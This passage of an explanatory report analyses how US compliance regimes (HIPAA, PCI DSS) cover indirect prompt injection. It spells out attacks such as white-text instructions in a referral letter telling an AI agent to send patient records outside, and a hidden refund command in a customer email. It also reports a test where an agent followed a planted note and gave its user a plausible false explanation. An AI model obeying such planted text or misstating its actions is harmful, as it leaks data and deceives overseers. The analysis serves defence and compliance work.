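# How HIPAA, PCI DSS, bank model risk guidance and medical device rules handle instructions hidden in data

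## What a hidden instruction is and how a rule could cover it

A hidden instruction is text placed in material that an AI system will read, written to make the system follow it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. It works against large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in a letter, a form or a web page can therefore act as a command.

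Hospitals, shops, banks and makers of medical devices now use language models, and all of them are already subject to compliance rules. In the United States, the main ones are the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the federal guidance on managing risk from bank models, and the medical device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of their wording predates language models. Whether they cover hidden instructions depends on the defined terms "malicious software", "injection flaw", "model", "device" and "incident". When a case falls under one of these terms, a specific duty follows.

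### How the attack works

Suppose the front desk of a medical clinic uses an AI assistant. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools, so it can open patient records, book appointments and send documents to other practices. A referral letter arrives as a PDF. It contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any system reading the letter to send the patient's full record to an outside address. The receptionist sees an ordinary letter and asks the assistant to summarise it and book the patient in.

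The assistant's software first extracts the text from the PDF. This usually discards colour and type size, so the white line looks like every other line. The software then combines the letter with the clinic developer's standing instructions and the receptionist's request, and passes them to the model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The developer may have put a heading between the instructions and the letter, but the model receives the heading as more tokens in the same sequence. The model then predicts what should come next. If the attack works, it predicts a call to the document-sending tool with the outside address filled in.

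The last check is whether the assistant has permission to open this record and send documents. The clinic's system finds that it does, because its job requires both. The assistant then sends the record out under a valid account, and the log shows the action as authorised.

The attacker doesn't need a login at the clinic, or even to have heard of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email version of the attack, in which the attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes at once. Hidden text in the message tells any assistant that summarises the inbox to forward a month of internal correspondence.

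The clinic example is invented, but Reco, a security vendor, produced a similar result in a test in June 2026. Its testers planted a fake routing note in a customer record and let a Salesforce sales agent running on Anthropic's Fable model work with the record. The agent had explicit orders to treat record fields as passive data and never to follow instructions in them. It followed the note anyway and queried the deals of an unrelated company, telling the user that it was checking for an overlap with an existing deal. That explanation was plausible, which suggests that a person watching the screen may not be much of a safeguard.

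### Why databases could fix this and language models cannot

The American telephone network had the same underlying problem in the 1960s, when it carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who could whistle a tone of 2,600 hertz into a pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, traces the real fix to a redesign in the 1980s that moved the commands to a separate channel, so that whistling no longer had any effect on them.

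SQL injection is the same problem in databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by inserting a visitor's entry directly into a half-finished command, such as "find the appointments of" followed by a surname. If an attacker types a surname, the punctuation SQL uses to end a value, and then another command, the database runs that command.

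Parameterised queries remove the cause of this problem. The program first sends the database the query with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out which words are the command and where the value will go. The program then sends the surname separately. Whatever the surname contains, the database can only look it up, so one made entirely of commands matches no patient.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an 8 December 2025 article for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explained that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give real instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one, and they can mark off the data and scan it for attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a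 technology that lacks it. Scanning for known phrases is the weakest method because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

A further difficulty, central to the account in Schneier on Security, is that people want the data to change what the model does. If a referral letter asks the clinic to see the patient within two weeks, a good assistant should act on that request. No formatting rule separates it from the request in white type, because the difference is in who is allowed to ask for what.

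David C therefore proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions on their behalf, to do something they lack permission to do themselves. In the textbook case, a compiler, which is a program that translates other programs, has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites it. Engineers can repair such a program by making it act with the user's permissions instead of its own. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" that no repair can make reliable, so its owner can only make attacks rarer and limit what a successful one achieves. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains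 after all reasonable controls.

The practical advice is therefore to constrain the assistant with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. David C quotes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes material from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The clinic's assistant could then summarise the referral letter but could not send records while processing it, because the letter's writer has no right to send them. This would stop the attack, but it would also remove much of what the clinic bought the assistant to do, which probably explains why many products do not work this way.

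David C argues from how the models work that the problem may be permanent, but the argument is not a proof, and its wording varies between "may never" and "can't". Schneier on Security predicts that researchers will eventually separate the two channels. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete solution, despite having a commercial interest in saying otherwise.

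### Neighbouring problems

Several other failures can end with the same record at the same outside address, and a compliance rule may treat each of them differently.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulation into the system's input box. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines it as a user's attempt to override the higher-priority instructions of the system or its developer. At the clinic, the attacker would be a dishonest receptionist, who has an account and a contract and whose name appears in the log. A hidden instruction is instead written by a stranger, without the receptionist doing anything wrong.

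A jailbreak instead targets the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, for example to get help with a weapon. The white line in the letter is an instruction to send a record to another practice, which the assistant does all day. A model can therefore be excellent at refusing dangerous requests and still forward the file.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips material into the data a developer uses to train a model. The resulting flaw is in the model that every customer uses. Deleting the referral letter removes a hidden instruction, unless the assistant has copied it into its notes, but does not fix a poisoned model. The terminology is not quite settled, and Schneier on Security counts malicious instructions in training data as a form of prompt injection.

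Malware is program code that a computer executes. The referral letter contains an English sentence and no code, so a virus scanner has nothing to match it against. The clinic deliberately installed every program that runs during the attack.

Finally, ordinary model error involves no adversary. An assistant may confuse two practices with similar names and send a record to the wrong one. The clinic can estimate how often that happens by testing the assistant on a few hundred normal letters. It would learn almost nothing about hidden instructions from the same test, because an attacker writes a letter specifically to make the assistant follow them.

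### How often attacks succeed

Measured success rates for hidden instructions in late 2026 range from less than 1 percent to more than 50 percent, even among models of the same generation. The figures below come from Anthropic, OpenAI and *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that the security vendor PromptArmor built from office tasks.

| Test | Design | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 1,804 ready-made attacks, 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% with fifteen |
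| Shade, newest version (Anthropic) | Self-improving attacker, 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% of attempts; 12.80% with added filters |
| Browser test (Anthropic) | 110 web environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attempts; none with full safeguards |
| Internal test (OpenAI) | Attacks by an automated attacker, GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
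| FrontierBreach (PromptArmor) | Attacks planted in long office tasks, five attempts | Gemini 4 Carbon; GPT-6 Astra; Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.4%; 7.6%; 10.0% |

Most of the spread comes from how hard the tester tries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built its benchmark with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark replays attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. With fifteen attempts, between 24% and 53% of attackers succeeded against most models from other companies, so Claude's 1.0% is a real achievement. But a fixed list of attacks becomes outdated. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after fifteen attempts at its release, as The Decoder reported, and 4.8% in Anthropic's September figures. The model was the same, but the report had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the test conditions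 had changed somewhat.

Shade, also from Gray Swan, is closer to a determined opponent. It refines its attacks by trial and error and practises on the same scenarios later used in the test. Anthropic calls this setting highly permissive, which is fair because a real attacker seldom knows the target system and risks discovery with each failed attempt. Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even with added filters that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it.

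When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's safety filters pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in that result went through the older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests without a failure. This is good news about the newer model, but less so for customers, who buy a system that includes both.

OpenAI's 0.21% calls for caution too, because the company also uses GPT-Red to train the model, which may make the score look better than it should. The comparison between types of attack is more informative. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in material therefore succeeded about 75 times as often as instructions typed by a user.

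PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from high numbers. But its tasks resemble the daily work of a clinic or bank more than the coding tests do. Its ranking also shows how much the choice of model matters, with attacks succeeding in 34.9% of cases across 21 models and in 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

Attack success rates against the best models are clearly falling. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the two-hundredth attempt. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of work, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The tests may differ somewhat, but test design alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

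Even a low success rate matters over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.21%, this is about 19% for a hundred attempts and 88% for a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, and TechRepublic notes that such percentages describe test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system. The formula only shows why a clinic that takes in thousands of outside documents cannot treat a rate of 0.21% as zero.

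### How a compliance rule works

A compliance rule turns a worry like this into a requirement that an outsider can check. For example, a simplified rule could require every merchant that accepts cards to find and fix injection flaws in its payment software before release and keep the test reports, or pay a fine. This rule has five parts: a scope (merchants that accept cards), a defined term ("injection flaw"), a duty (finding and fixing those flaws), evidence (the test reports) and a penalty (the fine).

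A rule's defined terms are the hardest part to apply to new technology. If a weakness in a merchant's software counts as an injection flaw, the merchant must test for it, and an assessor, a private professional who checks compliance, will ask for the test report. Otherwise nobody has to produce anything, even though customers' card numbers are in just as much danger.

A rule can cover hidden instructions by naming them. For the clinic, this might mean a duty to test the assistant on letters with planted instructions before using it, and to keep the results. It would then be clear that the rule covers the attack. But terms can quickly become outdated, and "prompt injection" dates only from 2022. So far the term appears more often in technical lists than in binding rules. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security with no power to issue fines, ranks prompt injection first among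 the risks of language model applications.

A rule can also cover the attack under a broader defined term. PCI DSS, for example, lists injection flaws, and a hidden instruction may or may not count as one. Coverage then depends largely on whether the definition describes a mechanism, such as code that a computer executes, or an effect, such as the disclosure of data to someone with no right to it. The white line in the letter fits a definition based on effect far more easily than one based on mechanism.

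Even when a hidden instruction fits an existing category, the duty attached to that category can cause trouble. A duty to fix injection flaws makes sense for SQL injection, where a fix exists. If David C is right, no merchant can fix these flaws in a language model, so the duty would probably lead to either a ban on the technology or a lot of paperwork falsely claiming a fix. David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix.

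Where no term fits, the general duty still applies. This is an obligation defined by an outcome or asset, such as "protect patient data". It names no attack or technology, so it covers the referral letter without any argument over definitions. Its weakness is that, to show it complied, the clinic has to think of the attack itself, decide which precautions are reasonable, and write down why. If it never thinks of the attack, the gap may go unnoticed until the records are lost, and a regulator will then judge with hindsight whether the precautions were good enough.

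### The four regimes

The Department of Health and Human Services writes the HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic protected health information (ePHI) held by health insurers, most care providers and their contractors. The department's Office for Civil Rights checks compliance, largely by investigating complaints and breaches, and enforces the rule through settlements and fines.

PCI DSS is a private standard for protecting account data, meaning card numbers and related data. It is written by the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded. Assessors check the larger merchants, while many smaller ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The card companies and the merchants' banks enforce the standard by contract, with fines and ultimately the loss of the right to take cards.

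The Federal Reserve and other regulators issued guidance on bank models, SR 11-7, in 2011 and replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026. Government examiners review how a bank manages its models, but guidance is not binding the way a regulation is, so regulators must base any penalty on other powers, such as their authority to act against unsafe banking practices.

Congress sets the basic duties for medical devices by statute, and the FDA fills in the details through regulations and guidance. The FDA checks compliance by reviewing many devices before sale and inspecting manufacturers. It can keep a product off the market, issue warning letters, or seek recalls and court orders.

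## HIPAA: malicious software, authorised access and risk analysis

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, long before a clinic could buy an AI assistant to read its post. The current wording is in *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule requires "covered entities", such as the clinic, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle ePHI for them, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of that data.

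Two variants of the referral letter help test the Rule's terms. In the first, the leaked record, a letter about one patient contains an instruction in white text to send another patient's record to an outside address. In the second, the false summary, the instruction is to leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary the doctor will read. The assistant follows it, but the patient's record still lists the allergy and no data leaves the clinic. In practice, a patient might be more likely to hide a history of opioid misuse to get a prescription, but the legal questions would be the same.

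### Is a sentence malicious software?

The Rule defines malicious software as "software, for example, a virus, designed to damage or disrupt a system", but it does not define software. Text is arguably software when a language model acts on it, since the model turns a sentence into a tool call much as a computer turns code into an operation. By that reasoning, most of the clinic's post would also be software, including the request to see the patient within two weeks. The word "designed" could still separate the harmless letters from the harmful ones.

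That reply doesn't bring the leaked record under the definition of malicious software, because nobody designed the white text to damage or disrupt a system. The attack depends on the assistant and the clinic's network working normally. A hidden instruction to delete next week's appointments would come closer to meeting the definition. On a strict reading, the definition excludes even spyware that secretly copies files.

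HHS (2025) recognised this gap in its proposal to revise the Security Rule. The new definition of malicious software would cover software or firmware intended to carry out an unauthorised action that harms a system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of ePHI. Stealing a record would then be enough harm to meet the definition. But the definition would still be limited to software or firmware, so whether it covers an instruction written in English would remain open to argument.

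Winning that argument would do little for patients anyway. The Rule's duty on malicious software is to have procedures for guarding against, detecting and reporting it, and this duty falls under staff training. Training can't enable a receptionist to see white text on a white page. The duty is also "addressable", so the clinic must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it isn't, the clinic must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

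### Authorised access on a stranger's orders

The access control standard requires the clinic to have technical policies and procedures that give access "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". The assistant is a software program, and the clinic granted it rights to every patient's record because any patient may need an appointment. In the case of the leaked record, the system therefore gave access to a program that was authorised to have it. The standard concerns which program has access and, on its face, does not depend on where the program's instructions come from.

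There is, however, a respectable argument that a stranger who hides instructions in data gains unauthorised access. The Rule defines access as "the ability or the means necessary to read, write, modify, or communicate" data. A stranger who can make the assistant send a record arguably has the means to communicate it, and the clinic never granted that stranger any rights. This reading matches the confused deputy that David C describes, but it is very broad. A con artist who talks the receptionist into posting a record has also acquired the means to communicate it, and most people would call that a failure of training or procedure rather than of access control.

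A court ruling may make the wider reading harder to enforce. According to HHS, the court in a case about the M.D. Anderson cancer centre in Texas took "technical policies and procedures" to mean written policies on technical matters. HHS disagrees, and has proposed a new definition of "technical controls" to make clear that it expects working mechanisms. Until the rule changes, a clinic with a sound written policy might comply with the standard even if its assistant sends records to strangers.

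The related safeguards don't help much either. Authentication verifies that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be, and the assistant would pass that check. Encryption would stop eavesdroppers from reading the record in transit, but not the attacker who receives it. Audit logs would show an authorised program doing its job, although giving the assistant its own user identity would at least let an investigator distinguish its actions from the receptionist's.

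The leaked record fits most clearly under confidentiality, the property that data is "not made available or disclosed to unauthorized persons or processes". This definition depends on what happens to the data, and the person behind the outside address is plainly unauthorised. The clinic has a general duty to ensure the confidentiality of all its ePHI, and the leak falls within that duty even if every specific safeguard worked as written.

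The standard on information access management is also useful, because it governs how the clinic decides what access to grant. The clinic could let the assistant open only the record of the patient whose letter it is processing. This would have protected the other patient's data, but it would not stop the assistant from following an instruction to send out the first patient's record.

### The missing allergy

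The false summary is harder to classify. It discloses nothing, so confidentiality is intact. The data is also still available, since the doctor could open the record and find the allergy. The remaining property is integrity, which means that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner", and nobody has altered the allergy entry. The Rule suggests an electronic mechanism to confirm that ePHI is unchanged. One example is a checksum, a short value computed from a file, which almost always changes when the file does. A checksum on this patient's record would not detect the false summary.

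The summary is itself ePHI, because the Rule covers data a clinic creates as well as data it receives. But the summary was wrong when the assistant wrote it, and nobody changed it afterwards. The definition compares data with an earlier version of the same data, and a new summary has no earlier version.

The answer may then depend on where the software saves its text. If the assistant shows the summary on a screen and discards it, integrity is probably intact on a literal reading. If it overwrites the allergy list or last month's summary, it has altered existing ePHI, and the question is then whether an authorised program following a stranger's instructions does so in an "unauthorized manner". This distinction is odd because the patient may get the same prescription either way.

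A broader reading would treat the record and its summary as one body of information, part of which was lost before reaching the doctor. That reading fits the purpose of integrity better than the wording of its definition. The 2025 proposal would add or revise more than twenty definitions, but not that one. FDA rules separately determine whether software that writes such summaries is a medical device.

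### The duty to analyse risk

Most of these arguments do not affect the duty to analyse and manage risk. The clinic must conduct an "accurate and thorough assessment of the potential risks and vulnerabilities" to its ePHI. It must then adopt measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level". Both are required, so the clinic cannot replace them with an alternative. Neither depends on whether the attack is software or whose access rights it used.

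The current Rule doesn't define vulnerability, but HHS's guidance on risk analysis adapts a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation or controls that someone could trigger by accident or exploit on purpose, causing a security breach or a violation of the system's security policy. A model that can't reliably distinguish the contents of a letter from the instructions it should follow easily fits this definition.

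The clinic has to protect only against "reasonably anticipated" threats. By late 2026 it would be hard to believe a clinic that said nobody had heard of hidden instructions, because model developers publish how often these attacks succeed. A few years earlier, the clinic might have used that defence.

HHS prescribes no format for the analysis but lists elements that every analysis must contain. For the leaked record, the clinic's entry might look like this:

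| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Data and its movement | The assistant can open every patient record. It reads letters and portal messages from outside and can send documents to any address. |
| Threat | An outsider plants an instruction in an incoming document. |
| Vulnerability | The model cannot reliably separate documents from orders, and the sending tool accepts any recipient. |
| Current measures | A standing order to ignore commands in letters; the vendor's filter; activity logs. |
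| Likelihood | Medium, judging by the vendor's test results, the clinic's own trial with planted letters and the number of outside documents per month. |
| Impact | High: disclosure of full records, possibly repeated with every similar letter. |
| Risk level | High. |
| Corrective actions | Limit recipients to known practices; disable sending while the assistant processes outside material. |
| Review | Whenever the vendor changes the model or adds a tool, and after any incident. |

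Likelihood is the least certain part of the entry. Published success rates vary widely, and they measure how often an attempt works, so they are little help in estimating how often anyone will try it on a small clinic. HHS suggests that an organisation might set the risk level by averaging likelihood and impact. This could understate the risk from hidden instructions, because a low likelihood and a disastrous impact would average to "medium".

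The false summary needs its own entry, since a list of approved recipients does not prevent it. One sensible measure would be to have ordinary software copy the allergy list directly from the record to the top of each summary, so that the model could not leave it out.

The duty, however, covers only risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a lawyer who argues that the false summary leaves integrity intact can also argue that the analysis needn't include it. A prudent clinic would include it anyway, because the same weakness could make the assistant overwrite a record, which is a risk to integrity on any reading.

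### What is reasonable when no full fix exists

Whether a security measure is reasonable and appropriate under the Rule depends on the organisation's size, complexity and capabilities; its technical infrastructure; the cost of the measure; and the probability and criticality of the risks. None of these factors requires a measure to eliminate a risk. The Rule requires organisations to "ensure" confidentiality, but under its risk management provision they comply by reducing risks to a reasonable level. Some residual risk is therefore probably lawful, which matters here because vulnerability to hidden instructions has no complete fix.

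Even so, not every effort is enough. Ordinary software can restrict the tool to sending only to known practices, and that limit holds even when the model is fooled. A clinic that skipped this step and relied on a standing instruction to the model to ignore commands in letters would have a weak defence, since an agent in Reco's test broke that kind of instruction.

Disabling the sending tool whenever the assistant reads outside material is harder to judge, because the lost convenience presumably counts as a cost. But HHS has complained that organisations give too much weight to cost and too little to the other factors. If every affordable measure still leaves a high risk of losing whole records, the reasonable choice may be not to use the assistant for that task, as David C advises for systems that cannot tolerate the residual risk.

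### A deployment of nine agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a health technology company tried to secure nine agents it was already using. Maiti, a security executive, sorts the dangers into six groups and matches each to provisions of the Security Rule. Hidden instructions come under "prompt integrity", which Maiti matches to access control and to security awareness and training. The malicious software provision is part of the security awareness and training standard.

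These are the two provisions whose wording fits the attack poorly. The mapping leaves out the integrity standard, which most naturally covers the false summary. It also leaves out risk analysis, even though the mapping is itself a large part of one. Maiti still concludes that the Rule provides sufficient coverage when its provisions are interpreted with agents in mind.

The engineering is more persuasive than the legal mapping. Maiti proposes four layers of defence:

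- A sandbox isolates each agent from the machine it runs on.
- A separate program holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never sees them.
- Network rules block connections to destinations outside an approved list.
- Labels mark outside content as untrusted, and standing rules direct the model not to treat it as commands.

Maiti calls the labels and standing rules the most brittle layer, because they work only if the model follows them. The other layers limit the damage even after an agent obeys a hidden instruction. For the leaked record, the network rules matter most, but Maiti's lists of approved services include GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, through which an agent could still send a record to an outsider. To prevent this, the clinic would need to approve individual recipients rather than whole services.

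None of this is a test against hidden instructions. The company's March 2026 audit found four serious problems, all of them exposed passwords or keys, or files containing them that any program on the machine could read. Maiti reports that the agents followed injected commands less often with labelling, but gives no figures. Migrating to all four layers was also still a goal, though the agents already had the standing rules, the most brittle part of the design.

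The paper's claims of coverage also warrant some caution. In the abstract, Maiti claims defences against all eleven attack patterns from an earlier study of agents, but in the conclusion he claims only nine. One of those nine is a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but its dated stages span about five weeks. His argument for controls outside the model is sound and agrees with David C's, but the deployment adds little evidence of how well those controls work.

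### What a vendor contract settles

The clinic probably bought its assistant from a vendor, and the vendor may rent the language model from another company. If the vendor handles ePHI on the clinic's behalf, it is a business associate. The clinic then needs a written contract in which the vendor agrees to comply with the Security Rule, to require the same by contract of any subcontractor that handles the data, and to report security incidents it becomes aware of. The clinic doesn't need its own contract with the subcontractor.

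The contract establishes that the vendor has its own security duties, including a risk analysis, but it does not transfer the clinic's duties. The clinic decides which letters the assistant reads and which tools it may use, and the vendor may know little about either. HHS says that with cloud-based health records, the provider and the vendor generally both have direct management control over the same data. Control may well overlap in a similar way when an AI assistant runs on a vendor's servers.

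The required terms omit much of what matters for hidden instructions, including who must test the assistant with planted letters, what success rate is acceptable, and who pays when an attack works. The reporting term is also weak in practice, because a vendor whose logs show an authorised program sending a document may never learn that anything went wrong. The clinic can negotiate terms on all of these points, but a small practice has little leverage over a large software company.

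The 2025 proposal would also make the clinic obtain written verification that the vendor has deployed the Rule's technical safeguards, backed by an expert's analysis. This would catch a vendor with no encryption. It might be less effective against hidden instructions, because an expert could truthfully certify that only authorised programs have access even if one of those programs could follow such instructions.

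### What the proposed rule says about AI

In the part of the 2025 proposal on new technologies, HHS says that attackers use AI to write better phishing messages and may use it to build malicious code that changes itself to avoid detection. It also says that AI can leak personal data, since generative tools have reproduced names and personal details from their training data. HHS doesn't mention prompt injection there, although the term was more than two years old by then, or describe any other attack that takes over a clinic's own AI tool through the material it reads.

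The most useful passage is on risk analysis. HHS expects any organisation that uses AI to include the tool in its risk analysis and to consider, among other things, the type and amount of ePHI the tool accesses, to whom the data is disclosed, and who receives the output. These questions cover the data the tool handles and where it goes. To address hidden instructions, the clinic also has to ask who can supply text that the tool reads. The words "among other things" allow for that question, but the clinic has to raise it itself.

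Other parts of the proposal would help indirectly. The clinic would have to list its AI software in an inventory and map how ePHI moves through its systems, which should reveal that an assistant with access to every record also reads letters from strangers. HHS also proposed defining a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of ePHI, which clearly covers the white text that causes the leak. A yearly penetration test, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, could include letters with hidden instructions. The proposed requirement to install security patches promptly would help less, because no patch removes this weakness.

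HHS maintains that the Security Rule is technology-neutral and that organisations can secure ePHI in new technologies by complying with it. But it also asked the public whether any technology might cause harm that the Rule could not mitigate unless it was modified, and the confused deputy problem would have been a good example to give in response.

### A proposal, not a rule

None of these changes is in force. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS has moved the planned date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, and that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. The government's regulatory agenda now lists the rule as a long-term action. LeadingAge explains that agencies use this label when they expect no regulatory action within 12 months.

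In December 2025 more than 100 health care organisations urged HHS to withdraw the proposal, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). HHS itself put the proposal's first-year cost at about $9 billion. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Even if a final rule appears in July 2027, most new duties would apply from late February 2028 at the earliest, because the proposed timetable allows 240 days between publication and compliance.

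Many web pages nevertheless describe the Security Rule changes as final. Some of the confusion may come from a different measure that HHS issued in November 2026. That measure amends the Privacy Rule and, among other changes, cuts the deadline for giving patients their records from 30 days to 15 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The clinic must still follow the existing Security Rule.

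### Enforcement so far

In October 2024, the Office for Civil Rights reached the first settlement in an enforcement initiative that prioritises risk analysis. Bryan County Ambulance Authority, an emergency service in Oklahoma, paid $90,000 after a ransomware attack. The office had concluded that the service never carried out a proper risk analysis. Most of the initiative's other settlements in its first year followed ransomware attacks or involved servers that exposed patient data, and none concerned an AI system.

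Those cases are weak evidence of how the office would treat a hidden instruction, because the failures were so basic. An organisation with no adequate analysis fails the duty whatever the attack was, so the office did not have to decide whether an otherwise careful analysis is still "thorough" if it omits a newer kind of attack.

A case about the leaked record would probably begin in the same way, with a report of missing data and a request for the clinic's risk analysis. Documentation would then be very important. HHS lists missing records of policies and missing records of completed assessments as common problems in its investigations. A dated entry with test results and reasons for each measure would be much better evidence than a later claim that the clinic had considered the danger. The office might never hear about the false summary, since no data left the clinic and the record looks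 untouched.

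## PCI DSS: injection flaws in payment systems

PCI DSS has a term, injection flaw, for an attack in which a program mistakes data for a command. The HIPAA Security Rule has no such term, and of the categories in the four regimes, this one comes closest to covering hidden instructions. It appears in Requirement 6.2.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The Council issued this version, 4.0.1, in June 2024, and it was evidently still current in July 2026, when Alicia Malone (2026) announced on the Council's blog a document mapping it to NIST's cybersecurity framework.

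An online boot shop can serve as the test case. Its support agent answers emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A customer who has already received a $480 pair of boots writes to ask how to waterproof them, and adds an instruction in white text to refund the order in full. The agent answers the question and refunds the full amount to the customer's card, and the customer keeps the boots.

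### Is a hidden instruction an injection flaw?

Under Requirement 6.2.4, a merchant's developers must use "software engineering techniques or other methods" to "prevent or mitigate common software attacks". The list of attacks starts with injection, "including SQL, LDAP, XPath, or other command, parameter, object, fault, or injection-type flaws". Programs use LDAP to search directories and XPath to search structured documents.

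The boots email works much like SQL injection, since in both cases the system treats a stranger's text as a command. The requirement's wording is also open-ended. Its list is "not limited to" the attacks it names, and "injection-type" suggests a broader category than a fixed set of database languages.

One argument against applying the rule to hidden instructions is that its examples, SQL, LDAP and XPath, are formal languages in which a developer can keep commands and values apart. English offers no such separation. The rule's history also suggests that it concerns code. The audit firm KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 6.5.1*, which explains the predecessor to today's rule, quotes OWASP's description of injection flaws as letting attackers "relay malicious code through an application to another system", and the white text contains no code.

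The other objection is that no coding technique fully removes a language model's vulnerability to hidden instructions. In its notes on Requirement 6.2.4, the Council explains that the aim is to catch "common errors that result in vulnerable code". Forgetting to use parameterised queries is such an error. But a developer who connects a language model to an inbox may write faultless code and still leave the system vulnerable, because the weakness is in the model.

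The current wording is "prevent or mitigate", so a company can comply while a weakness remains, provided its developers use sound methods to make attacks rarer and less harmful. That objection would be strong if developers had to prevent every attack, as under the old requirement, which KirkpatrickPrice described as one that applications be "immune" from injection flaws. A hidden instruction is probably an injection-type flaw, and a merchant can meet the resulting duty.

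Two other entries on the same list lead to a similar result. One covers attacks on business logic, including attempts to abuse an application's features by manipulating its communication channels, which fairly describes the boots email. The Council's examples include cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The receiving site accepts the request because the browser holds valid credentials. The browser is a confused deputy, so the standard already covers an older version of the problem.

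The other entry covers any vulnerability that the merchant has identified as high-risk under Requirement 6.3.1. Merchants must follow industry-recognised sources of information on new vulnerabilities and rank what they find, taking potential impact into account. Prompt injection is at the top of OWASP's list for language model applications, so a merchant whose agent can move money would struggle to justify ranking it low. Once the merchant ranks it high, Requirement 6.2.4 applies regardless of whether prompt injection counts as "injection".

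Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment software project jPOS, complains that the standard has "nothing to say" about agents that read messages and query databases. The standard may not mention such agents, but Requirement 6.2.4 can apply to a technology without naming it.

Requirement 6.2.4 also excludes third-party software, which is a more serious limit. If the shop's own developers built the agent around a rented model, the requirement covers their code but probably not the model. If the shop subscribes to a ready-made agent, the requirement doesn't cover it at all. The shop must still identify and rank the weakness, because Requirement 6.3.1 extends to third-party software, but ranking it does not prevent hidden instructions from triggering a refund.

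Compliance with Requirement 6.2.4 is also fairly easy to demonstrate. The assessor must examine written procedures and interview developers, but no one has to test the agent by sending it an email with a planted instruction.

### Malware and phishing

Requirement 5, on malicious software, fits much less well. It requires merchants to use anti-malware tools that detect all known types of malware and remove, block or contain them, so that malware "cannot execute or infect other system components". The boots email contains nothing to execute and infects nothing. A merchant may choose tools that continuously analyse system behaviour instead of scanning files, and these might flag an agent that issues forty refunds in one night, but a single refund would look like ordinary business.

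Requirement 5.4.1, on phishing, comes closer to covering hidden instructions, which are also deceptive messages meant to make their reader act. It calls for automated mechanisms to "detect and protect personnel against phishing attacks". But an agent is not personnel, and the Council defines phishing as tricking personnel into disclosing sensitive information. The shop's mail filter would still inspect the email, but such filters mostly look for forged senders, bad links and malware, and this email comes from a real customer and has no links.

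### When an AI system is in scope

These requirements apply to an agent only if it is in scope. PCI DSS covers systems that store, process or transmit account data, systems with unrestricted connectivity to those, and anything else that "could impact the security" of the data. This includes software that a merchant rents over the internet as well as software it owns.

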